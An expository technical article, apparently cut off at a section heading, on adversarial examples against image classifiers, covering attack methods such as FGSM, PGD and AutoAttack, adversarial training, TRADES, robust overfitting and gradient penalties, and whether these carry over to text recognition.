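# Adversarial training, gradient penalties and Riemannian methods for image classifiers, and whether they carry over to text recognition

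## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Research on it developed mainly around image classifiers, neural networks that use a picture's pixels to assign it one label, such as "cat" or "7". Such a network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still misclassify a copy that a person could hardly tell from the original. Researchers have tried to remove this weakness by training on altered pictures (adversarial training), by penalising networks whose error changes too sharply when the pixels change slightly (gradient penalties), and by measuring the alterations with a distance measure that varies from picture to picture (Riemannian methods). Nearly all of that work used handwritten digits and photographs, and it is much less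 clear how far it carries over to systems that read text.

The altered picture is called an *adversarial example*, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. Because the exact search is hard, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. The loss, which training minimises, is low when the network gives that label a high probability. The search succeeded on every sample they tried. In one set of photographs, changes too faint to notice made the network label every picture "ostrich".

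The changes also worked, to a degree, on networks that had not been used to find them. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained separate networks on each. A network trained on the second half misclassified only 5.9% of the examples made against a network trained on the first. Enlarging the changes to an average of 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), raised the error rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

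### Why small changes are enough

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The argument starts from a linear score w·x, the sum of the input values x_i, each multiplied by a weight w_i. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If each value can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or ε·m·n for n inputs with an average absolute weight of m. With the same limit on each pixel, the effect on the score therefore grows with n as images get larger.

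A colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard image set, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, which gives 3,072 input values. Suppose a linear classifier's weights all have size 0.01 and the attacker may move each value by 8/255, eight of the 255 steps of brightness. Changing one value shifts the score by about 0.0003, but changing all of them can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, about 0.96. Whether that changes the decision depends on how far the score was from zero. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives a perturbation that exactly reverses a linear score by moving every value by twice the score's size divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a score of 0.4, that is 0.026 per value, less than seven steps of brightness.

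Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Attacks built on a linear approximation fool deep networks. This is good evidence that linearity is enough to cause adversarial examples, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that it is the main cause.

Random noise does far less harm than an attack, and the same sum explains why. If each of the 3,072 values moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.017, which is about 55 (√3,072) times less than under attack. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result beyond linear models: where the boundary between classes is flat enough, noise has to be about √d times as large as an adversarial change to alter the decision, where d is the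 number of inputs. But an attacker who can search even a random 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times the minimum. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the network still got 51% of them right; adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large brought it to 0%. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) also reports that most networks in practical use fail only when the noise has very large variance. Resistance to noise is therefore a much weaker property than resistance to attack, and a character recogniser that copes well with grainy scans may have no resistance to attack.

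### What the attacker may do

A *threat model* sets out what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows of the model. The "how much" is usually a limit ε on the size of δ, and size can mean different things depending on the norm:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every value move by eight steps.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
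- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so the attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels.

The same number means very different things under each. A shift of 8/255 in all 3,072 values has an ℓ2 length of 1.74 and an ℓ1 length of 96. A common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which allows a little over two steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly, or half the full range on one value alone. In the linear example above it could shift the score by 0.28 at most. (For each norm on δ, a "dual" norm of the weights gives this largest shift.)

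Researchers usually choose budgets that they assume are too small to change an image's true label. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The usual budget for MNIST is 0.3, because its digits are nearly pure black and white and remain legible after changes of that size. An attacker could also make changes outside these limits, such as rotating or recolouring a picture, and Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient.

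A *white-box* attacker knows the network's architecture and weights. A *black-box* attacker does not have the weights, and must either query the network and observe its outputs or build a substitute network and hope that its adversarial examples transfer to the original. Defenders generally have to protect against white-box attacks, because secrecy is a poor foundation for security.

### Two attacks, step by step

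The white-box attacker's main tool is the *input gradient* g, the derivative of the loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses derivatives with respect to the network's weights θ; the same calculation, carried one step further back, shows how the loss would respond to each pixel. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attacker and defender into one formula:

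min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker looks for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the defender looks for weights that keep even that loss low (the outer minimum). An attack tries to solve only the inner problem, with the weights held fixed.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, constructs an adversarial example in one step. It computes g, the gradient of the loss on the correct label with respect to the image x, and changes the image to x + ε·sign(g). This is the best possible attack on a linear classifier with two classes. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple model that distinguished 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, the attack is only an approximation, because the gradient may change between x and the edge of the budget.

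Projected gradient descent (PGD) drops that guess and looks again after each small step. In its ℓ∞ form:

1. Start at a random point within ε of the image.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

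With a budget of 8, a pixel of brightness 100 can range from 92 to 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient's sign later flips because other pixels have also changed, the pixel's brightness decreases again. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length.

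Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. The group conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and also used PGD as the inner step of a training method.

### Reading a robustness figure

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might have caused more errors. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes reporting clean and robust accuracy together as standard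 practice, and warns that measured robust accuracy is sensitive to the attack's settings.

How sensitive is plain from one CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. The budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ throughout.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on an independent copy with the same robust training | 64.2% |
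| FGSM on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, on the network itself | 45.8% |

A defender who stopped testing at the second row would have reported almost perfect robustness. Weak attacks can even produce impossible figures. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 after testing only with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A robustness figure is meaningful only when reported with its dataset, norm, budget and attack, including what the attacker knew.

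### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack that follows gradients can fail even when there are many adversarial examples close to the image, because the network's gradients may not lead to them. This is called *gradient masking*. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted by one leading conference that year and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Some passed the image through a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness, so that the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next, or chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

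The attackers got around each obstacle. For the rounding step, they ran the network forward unchanged and replaced the step with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. For randomness, they averaged gradients over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One defence that had kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its designers' attack fell to 0% at the same budget.

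Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none, accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation is unlimited, or a larger perturbation budget does not help the attacker. In each case an attacker with more power has done no better than one with less, so the stronger attack must not have worked properly.

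They concluded that a defence has to be tested against *adaptive attacks*, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. Researchers quickly adopted this practice, with mixed results. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the newer defences they chose, although the designers had tested almost all of them adaptively. Many of the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

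### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

A tailor-made attack takes skill and time, and its result depends on who makes it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of that loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, even an improved PGD on cross-entropy gave a robust accuracy of 79.67%, though the true figure turned out to be about 40%. Dividing all the class scores by a constant, which changes no decision, restored the gradient.

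AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far. One of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's scores. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks.

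AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, its results were comparable across papers, and RobustBench adopted it for its leaderboard. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

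Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but it can still greatly overestimate robustness. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives each real class a "dummy" twin and counts either answer as correct. AutoAttack pushes an image out of its true class, usually into the twin, which still counts as correct. An attack aimed at both classes at once cut the measured robust accuracy from 58.61% to 29.52%.

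With that caution, leaderboard figures show roughly how robust image classifiers are. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 186 models from RobustBench. Its CIFAR-10 models average 53.44% robust accuracy at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 76.36% at 0.5 in ℓ2, mostly because the second budget is much weaker. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ budget reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy, and Bunzel finds that papers on robustness seldom make this comparison.

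### One character or a whole word

All these definitions assume one label per image. They fit isolated character recognition, where each image shows one digit, letter or Chinese character and the network picks from a fixed list. The list may have thousands of entries, but the loss, the attacks and the two accuracies stay the same.

A system that reads a word or a line outputs a sequence, usually without being given its length or the boundaries between letters. Its loss has to score the whole string, often with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which sums over all ways of aligning letters with image columns. There are about 309 million six-letter strings, so an attacker has many wrong answers to target, and can also make the system drop or add a letter. A robustness figure for text has to state whether it counts letters or words, because the two can differ widely. If a recogniser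 under attack gets each letter right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets a six-letter word entirely right only 74% of the time.

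## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples, and researchers compare other defences with it. The network trains on attacked images instead of the originals. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples in 2014, and Mądry and colleagues replaced that one-step attack with PGD. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images with their labels.
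2. Run k steps of PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using the original labels.
4. Change the weights in the direction that lowers this loss.
5. Take the next batch and attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 used seven attack steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and training on MNIST used forty steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. One random start per image was enough because each image gets a new start every epoch.

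Step 4 does not obviously lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and shifts when they change. Danskin's theorem shows that if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum, the gradient at that maximum still gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neither condition holds for a real network, whose loss has kinks and where the attack finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiment, and the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

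Adversarial training needs large networks. A robust classifier has to give the same label throughout a small box around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider. This wider network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training and about eight points less with adversarial training. The adversarially trained version classified fewer than half the images correctly under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, which was much easier, adversarial training gave 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried with a perturbation limit of 0.3.

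### What it costs

Ordinary training sends each image through the network once forwards and once backwards. Every PGD step adds another pass in each direction, so a seven-step attack brings the total to eight of each. The attack's backward passes take less compute than the training pass because they don't compute gradients for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts a backward pass as two forward passes when it updates the weights and as one when it only serves the attack. By this count, an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and a seven-step adversarial one takes 7 × 2 + 3 = 17, a little under six times as much. The paper's own recipe, with ten attack steps and a loss that uses both the clean and the attacked image, takes 27, or nine times as much as an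 ordinary step.

Shortening the attack reduces the computation. The four ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used only three PGD steps in training, which by the same count takes about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Cutting the attack to a single step can make training collapse, as discussed under gradient penalties. One FGSM-trained network in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had 84.89% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 0.00% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

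### TRADES

Mądry's loss puts two failures together. A network can get an attacked image wrong because it would have got the original wrong too, or because it gets the original right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

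They built a training method, TRADES, on this split. It minimises the average over images x with labels y of

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.) The accuracy term, on the left, is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The stability term compares the network's output on the attacked image with its output on the clean one, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are; some of the Riemannian methods use the Fisher–Rao distance here instead. The correct label does not appear in the stability term, so it can also use images that nobody has labelled.

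The attack inside the loop therefore searches for the perturbation that moves the output furthest from f(x), regardless of the label. At x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero, so the attack starts from x plus a very small amount of random noise.

The weight β controls how much clean accuracy training gives up for stability. At β = 0 the method is ordinary training. With a very large β, the network can do best by giving every image the same answer, which no attack can change. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which a constant answer is more robust. Points lie on a line, and the correct label flips every ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error but 100% robust error, because an attacker can always push a point into the next interval. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets half the points wrong with or without an attack.

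On real images the effect of β depends on the dataset. These figures are for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 (ℓ∞ budget 0.031, just under 8/255, 20-step PGD) and a small network on MNIST (ℓ∞ budget 0.1, 40-step PGD):

| β | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | MNIST clean | MNIST robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 99.41% | 91.09% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 99.28% | 94.75% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 99.16% | 95.65% |

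On CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18. Raising β further to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points but adds only 6 points of robust accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because digits are easier to classify, which gives some reason to expect a smaller loss on other sets of clean, well-separated characters.

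With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Mądry's network. AutoAttack later lowered these figures to 53.08% and 44.04%, leaving the gap about the same.

### More data and larger networks

Since then, work on CIFAR-10 has mostly used more images and larger networks. All the figures below come from RobustBench, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). They are measured with AutoAttack, or with a stronger attack where someone has found one. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width.

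| Year | Training | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled images | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | CIFAR-10 images only | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | With extra images | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | With 100 million generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
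| 2023 | With 50 million better generated images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | With 300 million generated images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two rows for 2020 are the most informative because they come from one paper and one architecture. Extra images added almost nine points of robust accuracy and almost six of clean accuracy, so CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images are evidently too few for this kind of training. From 2021 the extra images came from generative models, and their quality mattered as well as their number. The 2023 network was trained on half as many generated images as the 2021 one and did better on both measures.

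The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which was still first on the CIFAR-10 list in April 2026, though the list had no entry newer than 2024. Bunzel gives 75.28% for the most robust model, but that figure belongs to a variant of the same network with an added component, MeanSparse, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. When the attackers used a smooth approximation of MeanSparse to compute gradients, the variant's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. In the model tables that Croce and colleagues maintain, every network with MeanSparse now has a lower robust accuracy than the corresponding network without it, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and ImageNet.

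Newer work often starts from much smaller networks. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) adds a component to an adversarially trained 18-layer network and reports a 4.99% gain in its combined robustness score on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Such gains may be useful where computing power is limited, but they have not set a new record.

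### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of the same would eventually solve the problem. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using generators of different quality, and fitted a formula to the results. With images of perfect quality it reduces to

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and A, B, E, α and β constants to be fitted (this β has nothing to do with the weight in TRADES). The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E remains however large they become.

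The fit implies that network and dataset should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the compute, the numbers of parameters and training images should each roughly triple. By that standard, the 2023 record-holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained longer with the same total compute, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the 2023 network, which had 267 million parameters.

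The long-range forecast was much less encouraging. Robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. Their best network had used a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude can easily be wrong about where the curve flattens, but it is better evidence that the current approach improves very slowly with scale.

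The group then tested whether people would do better than their best network, which AutoAttack had fooled on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members labelled the attacked versions of those images, then the originals. Each scored at least 21 percentage points lower on the attacked versions, and their average accuracy on those was only about 64%. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the network got right, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

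Some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. The group classed 727 as invalid, based on the answers of the three people and GPT-4. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. In the rest, no object was clearly visible. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

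Three raters from the authors' own laboratory are a small and not very independent sample, and no attack was designed to fool them, so 90.46% is not strictly a human robust accuracy. But the study does undermine the assumption that a perturbation of 8/255 never changes what a picture shows. Attacks of this size on an ordinary network usually look like faint noise, whereas an attack on a robust network has to alter something the network relies on, which people may rely on too. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* argues, however, that robustness does not by itself make a network classify as people do.

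### ImageNet

ImageNet accuracies are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because ImageNet has larger pictures and a hundred times as many classes, and the ℓ∞ budget is only 4/255. At this budget, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, from 76.52% to zero. Croce and colleagues list an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 with 62.56% clean and 29.22% robust accuracy, and one from 2020 with 64.02% and 34.96%.

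Newer architectures have brought most of the progress since. In 2023, Swin-L, a large transformer (a network that relates patches of the image to one another), reached 78.92% clean accuracy and 59.56% robust accuracy. The top entry in May 2026, another Swin-L from a 2023 paper, had 78.62% and 59.68%. The smaller Swin-B reaches 56.16% robust accuracy with adversarial training, and a gradient penalty comes within five points of that. The list only covers submitted models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) trained far larger models on far larger datasets and is not included, so 59.68% is the best listed result but may not be the record.

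### The loss of clean accuracy

Robust networks still make more mistakes on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared the models on RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the robust models' accuracy on unperturbed images was lower by an average of 7.6 points at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.5 points at 0.5 in ℓ2. The average gap was 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. For about half the models, he had to use a network with a similar architecture rather than the same one. Counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0 points and barely changes the others.

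CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 have the same image size and perturbation budget, but CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class. Either difference could explain the larger loss of accuracy. Chinese character recognition also involves thousands of classes, often with few samples of each, so results on MNIST, where robustness comes with almost no loss of accuracy, may be a poor guide to it.

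The loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable in Zhang's toy example, but only because points with different labels lie within ε of each other, which pictures of cats and lorries seldom do. The results with extra data suggest that much of the loss comes from a shortage of images, since clean and robust accuracy rose together. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) addresses the shortage with unlabelled images. It first trains an ordinary classifier, uses that classifier's outputs as labels for the unlabelled images, and then trains a robust network on all the images with a loss function such as TRADES. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) instead leaves the most informative parts of each picture unperturbed during training, though the attacker may change any part of it in the tests.

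Another remedy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of this kind, reaches 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy on ImageNet. Its clean accuracy is 2.6 points higher than that of the 2023 Swin-L and its robust accuracy is 1.1 points lower, but it runs two large networks on every image. None of these remedies has closed the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ten most robust models in Bunzel's survey are on average almost six points behind the best ordinary classifier.

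### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning it is usually safe to train for as long as one can afford, because accuracy on new images goes on improving or at least does not fall. Adversarial training is different. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated Mądry's CIFAR-10 experiment and tracked robust accuracy on the test images throughout. It jumped to 56.8% soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each weight update), and then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on the attacked training images kept falling. They call this *robust overfitting*, and they found it on every dataset they tried, including SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street:

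| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

The attack is PGD, so AutoAttack would give lower figures.

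The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the weights from the best point. Rice and colleagues also tried penalising large weights, masking parts of the training images, and blending images. None of these methods, used alone and trained to the end, did better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled images raised the peak robust accuracy, but it fluctuated so much that one still had to choose the right moment to stop.

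Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training came from when TRADES training was stopped. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the published 43.4% for TRADES against the same attack. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose from 44.1% at best to 50.6%. Any new defence may also look better than it is if it is compared with a baseline trained for too long. The best checkpoints in these experiments were chosen on the test images, so their reported errors are slightly too low. Choosing checkpoints on held-out training images would avoid this bias.

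Generated data makes it harder for the network to memorise training images, because each image can be shown fewer times. In most of Bartoldson's runs for the scaling formula, the network was trained on each image only once.

### Other budgets and other norms

Adversarial training protects a network against the perturbations used in training. Mądry's networks did at least as well at budgets smaller than the training budget, as expected, because the larger set of perturbations contains the smaller. This guarantee does not extend to larger budgets, and the MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3.

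Changing the norm is less straightforward because the sets of allowed perturbations only partly overlap. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over more than about 250 of the 3,072 input values changes none of them by more than 8/255. Training in ℓ∞ covers changes of that kind. If the attacker puts the whole budget on a handful of values, each changes by far more than any value did in training. Mądry's MNIST network kept good accuracy under ℓ2 attacks up to a length of 4.5, but the test used only PGD, and a different attack might have reduced accuracy further.

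Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks can also do badly on natural disturbances. Croce and colleagues added heavy fog to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three ℓ∞-trained networks got 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case, and they note that adversarial training helps on average across a standard set of corruptions such as noise and blur. But a high RobustBench score does not guarantee that a system will cope with bad weather or faded print.

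The direct response is to train on several norms at once, which Rice and colleagues list among the variants of PGD training. Each training step attacks every image in the batch separately under each norm, then updates the weights using either the highest loss or the average loss. With three norms and ten attack steps each, the attacks alone take about as much compute as sixty forward passes per image, twenty times an ordinary training step. If an attacker can choose among the norms, the network's accuracy can be no higher than its accuracy under the worst one. The training also covers only the norms included in it, and a stain or a pen stroke across a letter may not be small in any of them.

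## The 2015 family of gradient penalties

Adversarial training changes the images a network trains on, and a gradient penalty adds a term to its loss. In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) showed that the two are nearly equivalent for small perturbations, whatever norm limits the perturbation. Their paper starts from the same min-max problem between attacker and defender as Mądry and colleagues' work on PGD training, which came out two years later.

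### From the worst perturbation to a penalty

For a deep network nobody can find the worst perturbation exactly. Lyu and colleagues therefore approximate the loss near the image x by a linear function, its first-order expansion:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ

The attacker now only has to make g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |δ_i|^p. Setting p to 1 or 2 gives the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, and as p grows without limit the result approaches the ℓ∞ norm. The solution takes four steps:

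1. The best δ uses the whole budget, because lengthening a shorter one would raise g·δ further.
2. Each δ_i has the same sign as g_i, so that no pixel's contribution is negative.
3. At the best point, shifting a little of the budget from one pixel to another gains nothing. For p above 1, this requires |δ_i|^(p−1) to be proportional to |g_i|.
4. Scaling the result to length ε gives

δ_i = ε · sign(g_i) · (|g_i| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

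With this δ, the product g·δ comes to exactly ε‖g‖_q. The defender's task is then approximately to choose weights that minimise

L(x) + ε‖g‖_q

The second term is a gradient penalty. Training can reduce it only by making the loss less sensitive to the pixels of the training images.

The norm with exponent q is the *dual norm* of the one with exponent p. The dual norm of g is the largest value that g·δ can take when δ has length at most 1, so it measures how much a perturbation can increase the loss per unit of length, to first order. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, every entry of the gradient contributes to the increase, which is proportional to the sum of their absolute values, the ℓ1 norm. If only the total change is limited, the attacker does best to change only the pixel where the gradient is largest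 in absolute value, so the increase is proportional to the ℓ∞ norm. The definition works for any norm, including those in the Riemannian methods, where the measure of length depends on the image.

### One gradient under three norms

Take an image of two pixels with gradient g = (3, −4) and a budget of ε = 0.1.

| Norm limiting δ | Best δ | Dual norm of g | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (p = ∞) | (0.1, −0.1) | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0.7 |
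| ℓ2 (p = 2) | (0.06, −0.08) | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 0.5 |
| ℓ1 (p = 1) | (0, −0.1) | 4 | 0.4 |

The exponent 1/(p−1) accounts for the differences. For p = ∞ it is zero, so every bracket becomes 1, only the signs remain, and the formula reduces to FGSM. For p = 2 the exponent is 1, and δ points along the gradient. As p approaches 1 the exponent grows without limit. Raised to that exponent, the first pixel's bracket, 3/4, shrinks to zero while the second pixel's, 4/4, stays at 1, so the whole budget goes to the second pixel.

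The three rises in loss do not show which attacker is most dangerous, because the same ε allows much more change under ℓ∞ than under ℓ1. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) suggests multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by d^(1/p) to get the ℓp budget for an image with d inputs, which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. In the two-pixel example, this raises the ℓ2 budget to 0.141 and the ℓ1 budget to 0.2, and the loss rises by 0.7 under ℓ∞, 0.71 under ℓ2 and 0.8 under ℓ1.

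Lyu and colleagues preferred p = 2. They objected that the p = ∞ penalty treats some directions in pixel space differently from others, and that the p = 1 penalty acts on only one pixel at a time.

### Training on perturbed images

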